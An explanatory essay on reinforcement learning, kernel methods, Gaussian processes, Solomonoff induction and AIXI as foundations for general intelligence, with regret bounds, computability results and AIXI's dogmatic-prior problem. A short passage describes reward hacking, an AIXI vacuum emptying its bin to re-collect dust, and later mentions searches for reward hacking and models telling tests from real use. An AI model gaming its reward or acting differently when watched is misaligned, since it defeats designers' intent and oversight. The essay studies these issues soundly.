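# Reinforcement learning, kernel methods, Gaussian processes and Solomonoff induction as routes to general intelligence

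## Four kinds of learner and the questions asked of them

Machine learning is the study of programs that improve with data or experience instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in full. Most of these programs do one job. General intelligence is the ability to learn and succeed at a very wide range of tasks, including ones the designers never anticipated. Researchers have proposed or examined four approaches as foundations for it: reinforcement learning, kernel methods, Gaussian processes and Solomonoff induction. Companies use reinforcement learning to train today's leading AI systems. Kernel methods and Gaussian processes are practical statistical tools with an unusually complete theory, while Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

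Every learner faces the difficulty that many different rules fit any finite set of data. One rule that fits 2, 4, 6 gives 8 as the next number, and another gives 37. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well, and a learner without it could not predict at all.

### Reinforcement learning

Take a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot is the agent and the flat is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (a camera image, a bump against a chair leg), takes an action (turn, drive, switch on the suction) and gets a reward, which is a single number, say one point for each gram of dust it collects. Its policy is the rule that leads from what it has observed to what it does next. To learn is to change the policy so that the total reward rises:

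$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. The total matters more than any single reward. An agent earns nothing for crossing a bare hallway, but it has to cross it to find the dusty bedroom at the other end, where it can earn rewards.

The reward signal "defines the goal of the agent", according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). If the designer wants a clean floor, the agent receives only a number representing that goal. Nearly everything else is open. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the approach as more complicated than training a classifier or a language model, because designers can make many different assumptions about the environment, the agent's internal state and how both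 policy and state change with new data. Reinforcement learning therefore needs another method within it to apply what the agent learned in one room to the next.

### Kernel methods and Gaussian processes

An estate agent who values a house looks up recent sales and gives more weight to houses like this one. A kernel method does the same by arithmetic. The kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and the predicted price of a new house $x$ is a weighted vote of past prices:

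$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\, y_i$$

where $y_i$ is the price in past sale $i$. The weight $w_i(x)$ follows from the kernel. It depends on how similar house $i$ is to the new one, and also on how similar the past sales are to one another, so that a block of near-identical flats does not swamp the vote. The inductive bias sits in the kernel. If the kernel compares houses by floor area alone, the method will never learn that a motorway next door lowers the price, however many sales it has on file.

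A Gaussian process reaches the same result from probability theory. A prior is the set of probabilities a learner assigns to hypotheses before it sees data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescaling so that the total is one. Suppose one coin in a hundred in a box has two heads and the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it has two heads rises from 1% to about 91%, because a fair coin would do this only once in 1,024 tries on average.

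In a Gaussian process, the hypotheses are functions, here all the ways price might depend on a house's features, and the kernel determines which of them are probable before any data arrive. The posterior then gives a best estimate and a standard deviation, which measures how far off the estimate may be. The likely range is narrow for a terraced house in a street with twenty recent sales and wide for a converted lighthouse.

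A Gaussian process's best estimate is identical to the answer from kernel ridge regression, a standard kernel method, once the settings for noise match. Kimeldorf and Wahba had this result in 1970, as *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) recounts. The Gaussian process adds a calculated uncertainty, which can also be interpreted without probability. With noise-free data, the standard deviation equals the worst error the kernel method could make over all functions up to a fixed level of roughness.

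A Gaussian process's uncertainty range is only as good as its kernel. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) notes that the kernel is hard to choose, exact calculation is slow on large datasets, and inputs with many dimensions require a lot of data. When the truth lies outside what the model's assumptions allow (misspecification), the range can be both narrow and wrong.

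### Solomonoff induction

Someone who picks a kernel for house prices knows something about houses, but it is less obvious what prior would suit a learner that knows nothing. Giving every possibility the same probability does not settle it, because two priors that both look neutral can disagree widely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates this with 1,000 balls drawn, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. If every count of black balls from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, an all-black draw has a probability of 1 in 1,001. If instead every sequence of colours is equally likely, an all-black draw has a probability of 1 in $2^{1000}$, and an exactly even split comes up about once in 40 tries.

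Ray Solomonoff's answer, published in 1964, was to take computer programs as the hypotheses and to give shorter programs more weight. Imagine a friend reading digits aloud from a sheet of paper: 9, 9, 9, and so on for several minutes. A program that prints nines for ever is very short. A program that prints nines up to this moment and then switches to the digits of a phone number fits what the friend has read so far just as well, but it needs extra instructions for when to switch and to what. The length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object is its Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff induction does not stop at the shortest program, though. It adds up all that fit:

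$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

$M(x)$ is the probability of the data $x$, and the sum runs over every program $p$ whose output on a fixed universal computer $U$ begins with $x$, leaving out programs that only pad a shorter one. Rathmanner and Hutter describe $M(x)$ as the chance that the computer's output begins with $x$ when coin flips determine its program. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has 1/1,024 of its weight. To predict the next digit, one compares $M$ for the data followed by a 9 with $M$ for the data followed by a 4. Both sums exclude programs that got an earlier digit wrong.

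A universal prior gives some weight to every hypothesis in a class defined by computability, and more weight to those with short programs. It guarantees a limit on total error that depends only on how complex the true source of the data is. However, using it exactly requires a sum over infinitely many hypotheses, which no computer can finish. A program can approximate the sum from below, but its user can't tell how close the approximation is.

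The prior also depends on a subjective choice of computer, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Rathmanner and Hutter grant that for any string, however intricate, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They treat this as a nuisance confined to contrived machines and assume a "natural" one, while conceding that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural.

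### Different jobs, and how they combine

Approaches like these are often listed side by side as routes to general intelligence. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) includes reinforcement learning and universal AI (agents built on Solomonoff's idea) among the candidate architectures, and notes that no formal framework yet exists for comparing them. They are hard to compare partly because they do different jobs. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction and contains no goals or actions. Reinforcement learning sets a goal and improves an agent's pursuit of it, however the agent makes its predictions. Kernel methods and Gaussian processes fit functions, which can represent anything a larger system needs to estimate, such as how much reward the robot can expect if it turns left.

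Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may be nothing more than optimal induction combined with optimal decision making. Marcus Hutter's AIXI combines the two in an ideal agent that predicts with a universal prior over environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Someone must still decide how AIXI weighs rewards now against rewards later, and no choice is uniquely right, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*. Hutter's abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), therefore slightly overstates the case in calling AIXI "a parameterless theory of universal Artificial Intelligence".

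Engineers also combine Gaussian processes with reinforcement learning on more modest problems, such as tuning a walking robot without too many falls. In Bayesian optimisation, a Gaussian process estimates how well each untried setting would work and how uncertain that estimate is. The engineer then tests the most promising setting. Zhou and colleagues credit such uncertainty estimates with improving both data efficiency and safety.

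### The four questions

The four approaches differ in kind, so asking the same four questions of each is more useful than ranking them. What can it learn? Can a real computer run it at the scale that hard tasks require? Can anyone prove, or reliably predict, how it will behave before it is switched on? Can its designers make it safe, so that it does what they intended without causing other serious harm?

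A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others. If AIXI controlled the vacuum cleaner, it could learn any flat whose workings a program could simulate, which on the usual view of physics means any flat at all. But no computer can run it. Its behaviour can be analysed in one sense, because Genewein and colleagues can state exactly what it maximises, which is expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Yet nobody can calculate its next move in a particular living room. Nor does the theorem show that AIXI is safe, because it concerns reward and not clean floors. If the robot can get more reward by emptying its bin on the carpet and collecting the same dust again, AIXI is the agent best equipped to discover this, and it will do it. Researchers call getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend reward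 hacking, and a greater ability to learn makes it worse.

### Where the approaches touch today's frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, that changes during training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of this training. In pretraining, the network works through billions or trillions of examples. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and each error slightly changes the weights. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

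Post-training follows, and reinforcement learning is a large part of it. The model is now the agent, the text it writes is its action, and a grader supplies the reward. The grader may reflect the preferences of human judges, or it may be a program that checks whether a sum is right or code runs. Microsoft AI (2026) writes that the earlier stages of training give its model MAI-Thinking-1 "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but leave the model's conduct unspecified. OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety and capability document that accompanies a release) that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. In the later card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists safety improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers, which shows that developers work on safety in both pretraining and post-training.

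Solomonoff induction is not a stage in this process, but pretraining is related to it. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor of text, because what can be predicted need not be stored. Genewein and colleagues regard pretraining as an approximation, within limited resources, of the universal compression that Solomonoff's theory describes, though they call the arguments that build on this view neither complete nor conclusive. No laboratory computes $M(x)$, and a resemblance in the limit does not establish how close any actual network comes to it. Kernels and Gaussian processes are further removed from this process. Theorists use them mainly as stand-ins for neural networks because they are simple enough to prove things about.

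### What each kind of evidence can show

The claims made for these learners have very different kinds of support. A theorem guarantees its conclusion only when its assumptions hold. For example, the uncertainty range of a Gaussian process is exactly right if the true function is a random draw from the prior, but the proof doesn't establish that house prices meet this condition. Readers can usually trust the proof, so their time is better spent examining its assumptions.

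Thought experiments test general claims. The best known in this field concerns ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white sock, which is neither black nor a raven, seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the sock is evidence, but only to a negligible degree, because the world contains far more non-black things than ravens. They admit that nobody has rigorously shown that any formal system of induction, including Solomonoff's, gives this answer. A single coherent case like this can refute a rule or reveal a hidden premise without any observation, but it doesn't show how often such a case occurs.

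Identifying causes requires a controlled experiment, in which researchers train two systems that differ in one respect and compare them. If the systems behave differently, and others can replicate the result, the difference in training is the cause. The weak point is applying the result to anything larger than the laboratory experiment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" even for finished products, meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system performs, or what risks it poses, in real use.

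Watching a deployed system avoids that step. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers both monitoring of the model in use inside the company and a search for reward hacking in its reinforcement-learning environments. One well-documented case proves that a behaviour can happen in a system that matters, but it seldom proves why, because developers change many things between models and publish few of the details. A clean record is even weaker evidence, because models can now more often distinguish a test from real use.

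Neither proof nor measurement can yet answer the remaining questions, the most important of which is whether any of these approaches, alone or combined, leads to general intelligence. For these we have only expert judgement, which can combine scattered evidence that no formula would, but can also reflect the experts' own commitments. Genewein and colleagues think it possible that present methods will go a long way towards universal AI, though they do not rule out fundamental shortcomings. One of them is Hutter, who devised AIXI. That is no reason to dismiss the view, but it would count for more if researchers with no stake in the theory also reached it.

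## What is proved about Solomonoff induction

The main guarantee for Solomonoff induction holds for any learner that averages over a list of hypotheses, and its proof takes one line of algebra. Problems arise when the list has to include everything a computer could generate.

### A predictor made of hypotheses

Suppose the data arrive as a string of bits, and the task is to state a probability for the next bit. A hypothesis $\nu$ is a rule that assigns a probability $\nu(x)$ to every string $x$. "Fair coin" assigns 1/16 to each string of four bits. "All ones" assigns 1 to the string 1111 and 0 to the other fifteen. The learner gives each hypothesis a positive weight $w_\nu$, its prior probability, and the weights add up to no more than one. The learner's own probability for a string is the weighted average, which statisticians call a mixture:

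$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

To predict the next bit, the learner divides the mixture's probability for the longer string by its probability for the string so far. This applies Bayes' rule, because hypotheses that gave the data a low probability contribute little to either number.

The sum has no negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them: $\xi(x)\ge w_\nu\,\nu(x)$. Theorists call this property dominance, and nearly every other result follows from it.

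A guarantee also needs a way to score forecasts. Log loss charges a forecaster $-\log_2 p$ bits when something happens to which it gave probability $p$. A forecast of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit and 1/1,024 costs ten. Over a whole string, the mixture's losses add up to $-\log_2 \xi(x)$. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a predictor chosen for comparison. Against any hypothesis in the mixture, dominance gives

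$$\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{w_\nu\,\nu(x)}\;=\;-\log_2 w_\nu$$

This bound holds on every string, as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction*. The proof doesn't assume that the data come from $\nu$ or any other random source. Even if an opponent chose the bits one at a time to make the learner predict badly, the regret would stay within the bound.

This example has three hypotheses: "all ones" with weight 1/2, "alternating 1, 0" with weight 1/4 and "fair coin" with weight 1/8. The weights may sum to less than 1, and here they sum to 7/8. The data are 1, 0, 1, 0.

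| Bit | Probability the mixture gave it | Loss in bits | Posterior of "alternating" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13/16 | 0.300 | 4/13 |
| 0 | 9/26 | 1.531 | 8/9 |
| 1 | 17/18 | 0.082 | 16/17 |
| 0 | 33/34 | 0.043 | 32/33 |

Most of the loss comes from the second bit, where the most heavily weighted hypothesis fails. By the end, "alternating" has a posterior of 32/33, and the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of 65/66, or about 0.985. The total loss is about 1.96 bits. "Alternating" would have lost nothing, so the whole loss is regret, and the bound is $-\log_2(1/4)=2$ bits. If the pattern continues for ever, the total approaches 2 bits without exceeding it. If the data had been 1, 1, 0, both patterns would have failed, and the regret against the coin would have been exactly 3 bits, which is the bound for a weight of 1/8.

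### From three hypotheses to every computable source

Solomonoff put every computable source of data on the list. A source $\nu$ gets the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program. These weights add up to no more than one provided that no program is the beginning of another. The regret bound then becomes $K(\nu)$ bits. If a source's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, a learner that doesn't know the source at first loses at most 1,000 bits more than one that knew it from the start, however long the data.

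Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that this mixture agrees, up to a constant factor, with the sum over programs $M(x)$ from the previous section. He also shows that no other reasonable prior gives a much better bound. If a short program can compute another prior, that prior's bound for any source is lower than the universal prior's by at most slightly more than the length of the program.

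If the source is a single computable sequence, such as the binary digits of π, the mixture's predictions converge to the correct bits. As the string grows, $\xi(x)$ never increases, and by dominance it never drops below the weight of the true hypothesis, so it converges to a positive limit. The ratio of each value to the one before therefore tends to 1, and that ratio is the probability the mixture gives to the correct next bit. The probabilities it gives to wrong bits add up to at most $K\ln 2$ over an infinite run. For "alternating" in the small example, the corresponding bound is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, and the sum over the four predictions is 0.93.

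Many sources are partly random, and no predictor can get every bit of a coin-tossing sequence right. The aim is then to match the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved a bound for this case 14 years after his original proposal, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls it the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity. In the form that Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give it, with $\mu$ as the true source,

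$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\big(\mu(0\mid x_{<n})-M(0\mid x_{<n})\big)^2\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+O(1)$$

Here $x_{<n}$ is the data before step $n$, and $O(1)$ is a constant that depends on the machine but not on the source. Ignoring the constant, the right-hand side is about 347 for a source with a 1,000-bit program. The expected number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 34,700, however many predictions the learner makes.

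Good probabilities lead to good decisions, at least when the decisions don't influence the data. Let each guess incur a loss between 0 and 1, and let $L$ be the expected total loss for someone who knows the source. By Hutter's bound, the mixture's expected total loss is at most $(\sqrt{L}+\sqrt{2K\ln 2}\,)^2$. For a 1,000-bit source, the bound is about 18,800 when $L=10{,}000$, which is nearly double $L$. When $L=1{,}000{,}000$, it is less than 8% above $L$.

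### What the bounds leave out

These bounds limit the total error but not when the errors occur, which matters for the later argument that someone could manipulate a universal prior. Hutter showed that after $n$ sunrises in a row, the predicted chance that the sun fails to rise next is about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. This is tiny for most $n$, but it jumps at numbers with short descriptions, so it is higher on day $2^{20}$ than on an ordinary day nearby. The bound on total error limits the number and size of these jumps.

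The bounds on total errors can also be far too pessimistic. If every observation is the same photograph, which takes a million bits to describe, the bound permits about a million errors, although anyone would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Hutter cites a sharper bound that covers only future errors and depends on how much of the source remains unknown given the data so far. After one photograph, it allows only a handful of errors.

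Solomonoff's universal prior has an advantage over classical priors in confirming general laws. Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible frequency of sunrises as equally likely. After 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, it puts the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. But it gives "the sun will always rise" a probability of exactly zero, however long the record, because its prior gives no weight to any single exact frequency. Solomonoff's prior gives that statement a positive probability from the start, so evidence can confirm it.

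Solomonoff induction's predictions converge with probability one, but they can fail to converge on some individual sequences. In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) recounts a result by Lattimore and Hutter that every universal mixture has some sequence on which its predictions fail to converge to a probability of one half, even though the sequence passes every computable test of randomness for fair coin tosses. Saarinen extends the non-convergence results to many other computable sources. The exceptional sequences have total probability zero, so this is a serious objection only if one wants a guarantee for each individual sequence.

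Bauwens and Kuznetsov found a limitation closer to ordinary machine learning. If every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule, the predictor's error on the repeated bits still tends to zero, but it can shrink so slowly that the total error is infinite. A predictor might also receive the sunrise record interleaved with the output of an unexplained black box. For some outputs of the box, the predicted chance of no sunrise tomorrow shrinks towards zero while the predicted chance of no sunrise on some future day stays at one. Every computable source has probability zero of producing such an output.

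A related gap affects classification. A program that distinguishes black-and-white films from colour films may be short, but Solomonoff's bound also grows with the complexity of the films, which is enormous for a realistic source. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a bound that depends only on the classifier's length, provided the classifier runs within a fixed computable time limit. Their bound applies to the sum of the errors after each is raised to any fixed power above one, which makes small errors count for less. If the errors are summed directly, the total can again be infinite.

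### Why the no-free-lunch theorems do not forbid this

If every string of bits is equally likely, the next bit is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever came before, so no method of predicting it from the past beats any other on average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a version of this "no free lunch" theorem for learning from labelled examples and notes that researchers often use the theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists. It then replaces the uniform prior with Solomonoff's, which favours simple patterns.

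Both results are correct, because they average over different things. Hutter puts equal probability on programs instead of on the data that programs produce. Fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs are more than ten bits shorter than a string of $n$ bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 compresses by more than ten bits. A uniform average over strings is therefore almost entirely an average over data without any pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) concludes that a preference for low complexity is enough for learning on low-complexity data, which calls into question the broader message of the no-free-lunch theorems.

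Solomonoff induction gains nothing on patternless data either. For a random string of a million bits, the regret bound against the program that prints the string is about a million bits, and assigning probability 1/2 to every bit gives the same loss. Using the universal prior therefore means assuming that the data have a description much shorter than themselves. This is far weaker than assuming a particular kernel or family of curves, but it is still an assumption about the world, and no theorem proves it.

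### Why universality costs computability

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formal rule that measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam held that such a rule should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern. He proved that no rule can meet both requirements.

The proof constructs a sequence that a given computable predictor predicts badly. A program runs the predictor to get its probabilities for the first bit, then writes a bit to which the predictor gives probability at most 1/2. It repeats this for each later bit, running the predictor on the string so far. Because a program writes the sequence, the sequence is computable. The predictor's log loss is at least one bit at every step, while the program that writes the sequence could predict it without any loss.

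The mixture can fail on a very simple sequence. At the start, the three-hypothesis mixture gives 1 a probability of 13/16, so the procedure writes 0, which rules out both patterns and leaves only the coin. If the procedure breaks ties in favour of 0, it then writes 0 for ever, and the mixture gives each later 0 a probability of 1/2. Adding "all zeros" to the list fixes this case, but the enlarged mixture fails on some other sequence.

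A mixture over all computable sources detects every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. The obstacle is that no program can list exactly the computable sources. Such a list would have to exclude programs that run forever without producing anything, and no program can recognise all of those.

Around 1970, Leonid Levin addressed this problem by including the defective programs. A source in his larger class may stop producing output after $x$, in which case its probabilities for $x0$ and $x1$ add up to less than its probability for $x$. A probability assignment that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. Its values need only be semi-computable, meaning that increasing estimates can approach them from below, as they can for $M(x)$. A program can list the whole class, and the mixture over the class also belongs to it, so Putnam's construction no longer yields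 a contradiction.

The remedy works for the probabilities of whole strings but not for predictions. A prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and when the estimates of both are rising, the ratio can move either way. Jan Leike and Hutter first proved that the predictions are not semi-computable, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. Suppose that a program could approximate the predictions from below. We write ones and keep refining the estimates until the estimated probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because a sequence that continues with ones forever is computable and the predictor converges on it. We then write a 0 and repeat the process without end. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2 just before each of infinitely many zeros. This contradicts its convergence on every computable sequence, so no such program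 can exist.

The predictions are therefore only limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the prior is still only limit-computable after rescaling to remove the leak. If the rescaled probabilities had estimates that only rose toward the true value, a lower bound on one outcome's probability would give an upper bound on the other's, and the whole prior would be computable.

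Sterkenburg argues that to use a limit-computable predictor, a forecaster has to stop refining its estimate and announce a number. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the forecaster as a whole is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule decides, the method still can't be carried out. Sterkenburg also shows that moving to still weaker notions of computability doesn't help, because the same arguments apply at each level. So although the universal predictor exists as a mathematical object, it seems that no predictor anyone can run is universal.

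### How much depends on the machine

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of universal machine can matter. Suppose that an interpreter written for machine $U$ can run any program for machine $V$, and that it takes up $c$ bits. Any program for $V$ becomes a program for $U$ once the interpreter stands in front of it, so for every object $x$

$$K_U(x)\;\le\;K_V(x)+c$$

The constant $c$ does not depend on $x$. Choosing $U$ when $V$ would have been better adds at most $c$ bits to the total regret. If $c$ is 1,000, this is negligible over a trillion bits of text. For a doctor with twenty observations of a new disease, it can determine the prediction, because a difference of 1,000 bits in program length changes the prior weight by a factor of $2^{1000}$. Hutter concedes that predictions for strings shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary. He proposes putting all existing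 scientific knowledge before the data, which makes the string long and the result less sensitive to the choice among reasonable machines.

Sterkenburg notes that how reassuring the theorem is depends on whether the machines or the sequence is chosen first. For any two fixed machines, the difference between their complexities per bit shrinks toward zero as a sequence grows. But if the sequence is fixed first, one can find machines whose complexities for it differ by any amount. The theorem's limited guarantee also applies only when each hypothesis is weighted by its shortest program. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* instead weights each hypothesis by the probability that random code produces it, and changing the machine can change these weights by more than a constant factor.

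Another answer defenders give to the charge of subjectivity is that, on data from any computable source, two Solomonoff predictors on different machines both converge to the true probabilities with probability one, and therefore to each other. Defenders answer the separate charge that the method is uncomputable by saying that computers can approximate it.

According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that nobody can give both answers at once. Putnam's argument applies to any computable approximation, so there is some computable sequence that the approximation never learns. Two approximations can fail on different sequences, and then their predictions need not converge. In the small example, suppose one learner uses the three hypotheses from before, and another also gives the spare weight of 1/8 to "all zeros". After four zeros, the four-hypothesis learner gives another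 zero a probability of 33/34, or about 0.97, while the three-hypothesis learner gives it 1/2 and always will.

Neth's dilemma removes the general assurance that approximations will agree, though it doesn't prove that they disagree on the data anyone is likely to meet. A physical computer can act only on numbers it has computed, even if, as a defender might reply, approximations are only a means of reporting beliefs that the uncomputable prior fixes. Someone who builds an approximation therefore needs separate reasons for the choice of machine and for the method of cutting off the calculation.

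### The gold-standard dispute

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his method, though uncomputable, could serve as "a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems". Hutter agrees that practitioners should aim at it, and Rathmanner and Hutter take a similar view. Hutter also lists crude approximations, including ordinary file compressors and the minimum description length principle, which picks the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. The theorems support part of this position by establishing what is possible in principle. One predictor has a finite total error on every computable source, in proportion to the source's complexity, and no other reasonable prior improves much on that.

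Sterkenburg objects that the ideal of Solomonoff induction gives designers little guidance. Any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and time limit, so describing progress in machine learning as an approach to the ideal rules nothing out. The advice to approximate the ideal also doesn't specify which of the infinitely many Solomonoff predictors to aim at, or which approximations do better in the short run. And no approximation is reliable on all computable sources, which is the one property that made the ideal worth copying. In Sterkenburg's view, the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and designers would do better to think hard about the inductive bias their method inevitably has.

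Defenders would add that the hypotheses should also carry weights that favour simplicity. Sterkenburg replies that universal reliability follows from dominance, which doesn't depend on describing the weights as a preference for short programs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) similarly proves that some predictors have the same optimality properties without being Solomonoff priors. Favouring short programs is therefore a convenient way to obtain dominance, but the proofs do not show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

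More recent mathematics gives the advice to approximate some content. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose expected log loss exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most $\eta$ bits, when the data come from the mixture itself. They prove that its total squared error on a source $\mu$ is at most of the order of

$$K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

With $\eta=0.001$ and a source of complexity 10, the second term is about 1. At complexity 100 it is about $10^{27}$, and the guarantee is worthless. A tighter proof could not remove the exponential term, because Li and Teng show that infinitely many sources can produce it. They take an opening string that the mixture gives a very low probability, say one in a million, and replace the predictions that follow it with 50/50 predictions. Replacing 10,000 predictions raises the average loss by at most 0.01 bits, because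 the string is so improbable under the mixture. But on a source that always begins with that string and continues in a fixed way, these predictions add 5,000 to the total squared error.

However, the extra error is only of order $\eta$ when averaged over sources weighted by their priors. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why large language models can do well on benchmarks overall but badly in rare situations. The result also partly answers one of Sterkenburg's complaints, because approximations can be ranked by $\eta$, with a smaller $\eta$ giving better guarantees.

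But the ranking depends on the choice of machine, because the machine sets the weights in that average. The ranking also does not restore universality. If $\eta$ were finite over an unlimited run, the approximation would converge on every computable sequence, and by Putnam's argument it could not be computable. So a computable predictor can meet Li and Teng's condition only for a limited number of predictions.

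Within such a limit, their results do give usable advice. If a task is at most $C$ times as common in use as in training, the error is at most of the order of $\log C + C\eta$, so adding training data for rare but important tasks improves the guarantee where it is weakest. The designer has to decide which tasks deserve more weight, a choice that sets the learner's inductive bias and that Solomonoff's theory does not determine.

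## What is proved about AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser

Solomonoff induction's guarantees assume that the learner's predictions do not affect the next bit. AIXI plans with nearly the same mixture of hypotheses, but its actions determine which data it receives, so most of those guarantees no longer hold.

### From a predictor to an agent

At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and gets back a percept $e_t$, which contains an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now an environment $\nu$, a rule that gives the probability of each percept after any history of actions and percepts. A discount $\gamma_t$ sets how much the reward at step $t$ counts, and the discounts add up to a finite total $\Gamma$. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment is its expected discounted reward:

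$$V_\nu^\pi=\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\, r_t\Big]$$

Dividing by $\Gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, and a policy that receives a reward of 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5 whatever the discount.

With $w_\nu$ as the weight that the universal prior gives to environment $\nu$, the policy's average value is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, V_\nu^\pi$$

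In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed $\Upsilon$ as a measure of intelligence, which they took to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Every policy has a score on this measure, and AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest score.

To pick its next action, an AIXI with a lifetime of $m$ steps works through every possible future:

$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big(\gamma_t r_t+\dots+\gamma_m r_m\big)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

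Here $\xi$ is the weighted average of the probabilities that the environments assign to the percepts, given the actions. Each "max" is a choice the agent will make later, and each sum averages over the percepts the environment may send back. With two actions and two possible percepts at each step, a 20-step plan has about a trillion branches, and $\xi$ itself is uncomputable.

No computable policy matches AIXI's score, but some come arbitrarily close. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a table of AIXI's choices for every history of up to $k$ steps is enough for this when $k$ is large, because discounting makes later rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the first 459 steps account for 99% of the total discount weight. Such a table exists, but no general procedure can work out its entries.

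### A prior that experience cannot correct

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and an untried action would in fact give 1. The agent's prior puts probability 0.6 on the untried action leading to zero reward forever and 0.4 on its giving 1 at every step. The expected reward from trying it is therefore 0.4 per step, so the agent takes the safe action. This tells the agent nothing new about the other action, so it makes the same choice at every later step and gets half the reward it could.

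A predictor with the same prior would recover at once, because it would see the outcome whatever it had forecast. Its prior gives the truth a probability of 0.4, so its regret is at most 1.3 bits. AIXI keeps part of Solomonoff's guarantee, since its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value while it follows that policy. But this guarantee covers only the actions AIXI takes, so its beliefs about those it avoids can stay wrong for ever.

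Leike and Hutter generalise the example. They take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and any universal mixture $\xi$. They define an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward from the first departure onward. They then mix the two, giving this environment weight $1/2$ and $\xi$ weight $\varepsilon/2$. The new mixture is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. While the agent follows the policy, both parts predict the same percepts, so no observation can change their relative weights. Departing therefore has an expected value of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is about 0.0099, so an AIXI with this "dogmatic prior" follows the policy as long as the expected value of doing so is above 0.01.

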